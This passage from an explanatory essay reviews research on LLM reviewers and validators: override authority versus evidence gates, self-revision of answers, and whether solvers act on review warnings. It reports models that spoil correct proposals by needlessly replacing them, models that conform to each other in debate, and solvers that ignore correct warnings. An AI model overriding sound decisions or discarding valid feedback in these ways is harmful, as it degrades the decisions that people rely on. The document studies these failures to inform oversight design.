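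Consistency is also easy to test. Madur included ten scenarios in two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict to both in at least nine of them. Another ten came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. Without reasoning, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on one to three of these ten, and with reasoning on one. (Three models improved, but only by one or two scenarios each, so this is weak evidence that reasoning helps.)

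A developer can also swap the validator's and proposer's roles, as in the test for auditors. Retelling the same facts from the other party's side would be another useful check for stories like those on Reddit. The verdict should still be against the same person.

A validator's track record on factual questions can provide the independent evidence that Christensen asks for. Many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as who knew what or what a policy would cost. If a validator often misreads what happened in a story, we have a reason to trust its verdicts less, and we can show these errors without deciding who was to blame. But a good record on facts doesn't show that a model weighs loyalty against honesty correctly.

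None of these tests can show which moral framework is right. A model that always found the writer blameless would be perfectly consistent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave that verdict on 91% of the stories in the first round. Agreement between models doesn't show which framework is right either. When all three of the main models debated in turn, they reached the same verdict on virtually every story, although Sachdeva and van Nuenen had chosen stories that divided people. Much of that agreement came from conformity. The average human view isn't an answer key either. Kirgis could measure how far a model's views were from those of Americans in one survey, but not whether the model or the Americans were right.

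People can, however, choose a standard and tell the validator to apply it. Its errors can then be measured, as they can for graders with an answer key. For example, a validator told to consider only harm makes a mistake if it rejects a verdict on grounds of disloyalty, whether or not disloyalty is wrong.

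## A reviewer with the power to replace a decision

Besides choosing a validator's standard, a developer must decide what happens when the validator disagrees with the proposer. The validator's answer could serve as advice, or it could automatically replace the proposer's. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured how much this choice matters by applying two rules to the same reviews.

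Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the final decision whenever a program can read it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation takes effect only if the reviewer also fills in a record showing that the proposal breaks a binding rule and that the replacement obeys it. A program checks this record against the facts of the task, and the proposal stands if the record is wrong or missing.

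The reviewers were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ali supplied most of the proposals to control their quality. When a model wrote the proposal, the same model reviewed it. The experiment therefore varies how much power the reviewer has, but not which of two different systems has that power.

### Three states of a proposal

Each task offers seven options. The decision must obey a binding rule, and it should be the best of the options that do. In the portfolio tasks, each option is a set of public projects. The binding rule sets a maximum cost (for example, 100) and a minimum coverage of a protected group (for example, 50). The best portfolio is the one with the greatest public benefit within those limits.

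| Portfolio | Cost | Coverage | Benefit | State, if someone proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 80 | correct |
| B | 120 | 70 | 95 | violating |
| C | 80 | 55 | 65 | compliant but suboptimal |

If the proposal is B and the reviewer recommends A, broad authority and the gate both allow the change, as long as the record correctly shows that B is over budget. If the proposal is C and the reviewer recommends A, only broad authority allows the change, because C breaks no rule. The gate would also stop the reviewer from replacing A, the correct decision, with C, a worse one.

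The spatial tasks have the same structure. Seven imaginary people each prefer a policy, represented as a point in space, and the options are points too. The decision mustn't be too far from one protected person's point, and the best option has the smallest weighted total distance to all seven people's points.

Ali tested 96 tasks of each kind, with one proposal in each state. The table shows what happened to the proposals that broke no rule when the reviewer had broad authority.

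| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals it spoiled | Suboptimal proposals it replaced with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Spatial | Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

With the gate, every figure in the last two columns would be zero, because nobody can prove a violation where there is none. Ali also notes that this follows from the rule, so the experiment's contribution is to measure the size of the effects. On the portfolio tasks, the gate protected 59.4% of the correct proposals from Qwen's changes, but also blocked improvements to 51.0% of the suboptimal ones. For Mistral, the figures were 40.6% and 87.5%. On violating proposals, the gate did as well as broad authority, except that Qwen made about two fewer of the best possible repairs on the portfolio tasks.

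### Incompetence or a habit of changing things?

The 85 spoiled proposals are weak evidence about review in general, because neither model could do the spatial tasks. Over all 288 spatial reviews, Qwen with broad authority ended with the best option 23 times and Mistral 24 times. Picking one of the seven options at random would have found it about 41 times. In an earlier version of the tasks, only one option obeyed the rule, so the reviewer didn't have to compare several that did. Qwen spoiled only eight of 96 correct proposals in that version, and Mistral spoiled five.

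Lack of skill can't explain the portfolio results, though. Mistral found the best portfolio for 84 of the 96 suboptimal proposals, yet it rejected the best portfolio on 39 of the same 96 tasks when Ali proposed it. Since 84 and 39 add up to 27 more than 96, Mistral must have recommended a portfolio in one review and rejected the same portfolio in another on at least 27 tasks. The two reviews differed only in which portfolio Ali proposed. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at least ten tasks.

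The reviewers' form may have encouraged this, since it always asked for a recommendation. Reviewers could recommend the original proposal, but the form had no explicit option to keep it. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the spatial tasks with a form that offered three choices: retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate if they could not verify the comparison. These are the results under broad authority.

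| Proposals | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 48 correct | kept all 48 | replaced all 48 |
| 48 compliant but suboptimal | kept all 48 | replaced 46, 30 of them with the best option |
| 48 violating | made 27 compliant | made 47 compliant |

With the old form, Qwen kept nine of these 48 correct proposals and Mistral kept five. With the new form, Qwen stopped spoiling correct proposals, but it also kept 19 proposals that broke the rule and improved none of the suboptimal ones. Mistral seems to have treated the form as an instruction to change something. On 30 of the 48 tasks, it recommended the best option in place of a suboptimal one but rejected the best option when that was the proposal. Neither model escalated any case.

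An option to keep the proposal is therefore not a reliable safeguard. Adding the gate to the new form made no difference for Qwen. For Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and blocked five changes that would have turned a compliant proposal into a violation, but it also blocked the 30 improvements.

### When the gate wins

Which rule produces more of the best decisions depends on the proposals. Ali's formula multiplies the gate's effect in each state by the share of proposals in that state and adds the results:

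overall effect = (share correct × effect on correct) + (share violating × effect on violating) + (share suboptimal × effect on suboptimal)

To find the break-even point, leave out the violating proposals and let q be the share of the rest that are correct. For Qwen on the portfolio tasks,

overall effect = 59.4 × q − 51.0 × (1 − q)

This is positive when 59.4q is greater than 51.0 − 51.0q, so the gate wins when

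q > 51.0 ÷ (59.4 + 51.0) = 46.2%

The threshold for Mistral on the same tasks is 68.3%. On the spatial tasks, where the reviewers rarely improved anything, the thresholds are only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral.

This restates the first section's break-even rule for overrides. The gate leaves every compliant proposal alone, so it does better whenever broad authority would corrupt more of them than it corrects. The threshold also depends on which options the reviewer has. With the option to retain a proposal, Mistral spoiled all the correct spatial proposals and improved 62.5% of the suboptimal ones, which raises its threshold on those tasks from 6.6% to 38.5%.

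In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) derived the same rule for models that revise their own answers to finance questions. They scored each answer by the facts it should contain, so their recovery and damage rates are correction and corruption rates for single facts. Averaged over three models, including both of Ali's, revision on the FinRank question set recovered 14.2% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 9.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, revision helps on average when more than 40.1% of the facts are missing or wrong. On FinQA, which tests calculations, the rates were 6.8% and 8.1%, and the threshold was 54.3%.

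### Proposals that the models wrote themselves

Ali also had each model write its own proposals for the 96 spatial tasks and then review them in a separate call. This gives a small test of the thresholds.

| | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals | 8 | 4 |
| Violating proposals | 14 | 3 |
| Compliant but suboptimal proposals | 74 | 89 |
| Correct share of the compliant proposals | 9.8% | 4.3% |
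| Share above which the gate should win | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Best decisions without review | 8 | 4 |
| Best decisions with broad authority | 3 | 6 |
| Best decisions with the gate | 9 | 4 |

Broad authority fixed two of Qwen's proposals and spoiled seven, while the gate fixed one and spoiled none. For Mistral, broad authority fixed six and spoiled four, and the gate changed no outcome. The thresholds predicted the better rule for both models, but Mistral's difference of two decisions could easily be chance. Under either rule, the models missed the best option on more than 90% of the tasks. In nearly all their suboptimal proposals, they chose the option closest to the protected person's wishes, so they had followed the binding rule but then neglected everyone else.

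### When breaking the rule is worse than missing the best option

The thresholds treat a violation as no worse than a compliant decision that misses the best option. In practice, going over budget may be much worse than choosing a slightly less useful set of projects, which would favour the gate. On the portfolio tasks, with equal numbers of proposals in each state, the gate made Qwen's final decisions comply 28.5 percentage points more often and Mistral's 4.2 points more often.

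For Mistral, the gate also produced the best decision 15.6 percentage points less often. The gate is still the better choice if breaking the rule adds more than 3.7 times as much harm as missing the best option. But a real system won't have equal numbers in each state, so a developer would need to estimate the share in each state first.

Ali suggests a mixed design in which the reviewer can correct proven violations on its own, while other improvements go to a vote, a person or a check that uses more resources. Nobody has tested this design. The existing results come from a single-author preprint on two small models choosing from tables of seven synthetic options. In these tasks, the program that checks the record could have found the violation without a reviewer. A gate is more useful where evidence of a fault is hard to find but easy to check.

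### What an evidence gate can miss

A gate checks only what its designers thought to include. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested this with reports on computer networks. The researchers planted one of four kinds of defect in each of 24 reports, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output. All 24 passed the system's automatic gate, which had no rules against these defects. A checker written for the four kinds rejected all 24 and accepted all six sound reports, but it would not help with other kinds of defect.

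The evidence must also describe the current version of the work. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter coding model received correct programs to revise. It broke four of 135 when given up-to-date test evidence, and 34 when given an outdated report of a fault. A gate that accepted the outdated report as proof would make those harmful revisions binding.

Designers also have to choose what happens when a check breaks down. *Viva La Vida* (2026) traces failures in a system that searches for mathematical proofs to counting technical errors as rejections while requiring unanimous acceptance. If each of five verifiers has an independent 5% chance of a technical error, these two rules together reject 23% of correct proofs even if no verifier finds a fault.

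Ali's system does the opposite and lets the proposal stand when the review is unreadable, which also has a drawback. When Ali made the form longer, 38 of Mistral's 288 reviews were unreadable. Under broad authority, the share of violating proposals that were made compliant fell from 100% to 85%, probably because many of the unreadable reviews left a violation in place.

Guo and colleagues built a gate that predicts how much of an answer is missing or wrong, and allows a revision only if the prediction is above the break-even threshold. It doesn't require proof of a fault. The revision can only add a supported fact or correct one passage. Across their tests, this method recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. An ordinary request to check and revise recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%.

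The limit on editing mattered as much as the decision to revise. When Qwen3-14B could rewrite the whole answer, its accuracy on FinRank fell from 35.6% to 27.4%, below the 31.1% it scored with no revision. The test had only 135 questions, so the fall is 11 questions. A gate like this could allow the improvements that Ali's gate blocks, but its predictions have to be good enough, and it needs questions with known answers to learn from.

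### When nobody acts on the review

A reviewer can also have too little power. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of organising copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. In the first, a pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, a solver answers it and a reviewer comments. The solver receives the comments as separate advice and can ignore them. In the second, a group, three peers discuss one shared answer and normally submit it only when all three approve.

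Uptake is the share of correct warnings after which the next answer differs from the one the reviewer criticised.

| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that point to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that receive a warning (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake of correct warnings | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct warnings that lead to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False warnings after which the answer stays right | 92.1% | 70.8% |
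| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right when it objected, but the solver usually kept its answer anyway, which also protected it from false alarms. The published rates imply that warnings led to about 270 corrections and 70 corruptions in the pipeline, compared with about 1,490 corrections and 840 corruptions in the group. Like Ali's broad authority, the group's rules allowed more corrections and more corruptions.

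Uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs, because a changed answer can still be wrong. After a correct warning, 15.1% of the pipeline's changed answers were right, compared with 30.6% of the group's. If the pipeline had matched the group's uptake but revised no better, it would have repaired about 14% of the errors its reviewer caught, half the group's rate.

It's also unclear how much uptake contributed to the group's higher final score. Within each attempt, review raised accuracy from the first answer to the last by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group, a much smaller difference than the one in uptake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the group's high uptake comes from its rules, since one peer's objection can stop the others from submitting an answer.

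One of their examples of a neglected warning shows why uptake and repair need separate measures. The problem asks for the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence from growing without limit, and the solver answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The solver submitted 1 anyway and failed. The correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's. If the solver had adopted the reviewer's answer, that would have counted as uptake, but the answer would still have been wrong.

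### Making a solver listen

Yang and colleagues tried two ways to raise uptake in the pipeline. In one, the solver had to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's comment. Uptake fell from 33.6% to 20% or less, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, so the solver could evidently acknowledge a comment without acting on it. In the other, the comment appeared next to the current answer in the solver's main instructions. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, but uptake still fell, to about 25%. Presenting the comment more directly helped, but apparently not by making the solver act on more of the correct comments.

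A reviewer's comment also has to contain something useful. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents learned only that their work had failed a check, then got another round of repair. The extra round increased how often they broke working code by 3 to 9 percentage points. The researchers conclude that telling an agent what is wrong is more efficient than giving it more attempts.

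Specific feedback can help a lot, especially with weaker models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked models to improve responses that contained planted faults. With feedback about the fault, a small model's success rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%, and a large model's from 86.3% to 95.6%. But models don't always use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found persistent resistance to it that neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the material could explain.

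Higher uptake doesn't always mean more solved problems, either. When Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison on 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, uptake was 9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the group. But the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems and the group only 58.7%, less than the 60.5% Gemma solved alone with several attempts. The group's warnings were again less precise than the pipeline's (72% versus 88%), so the group may have lost correct answers by acting on false alarms.
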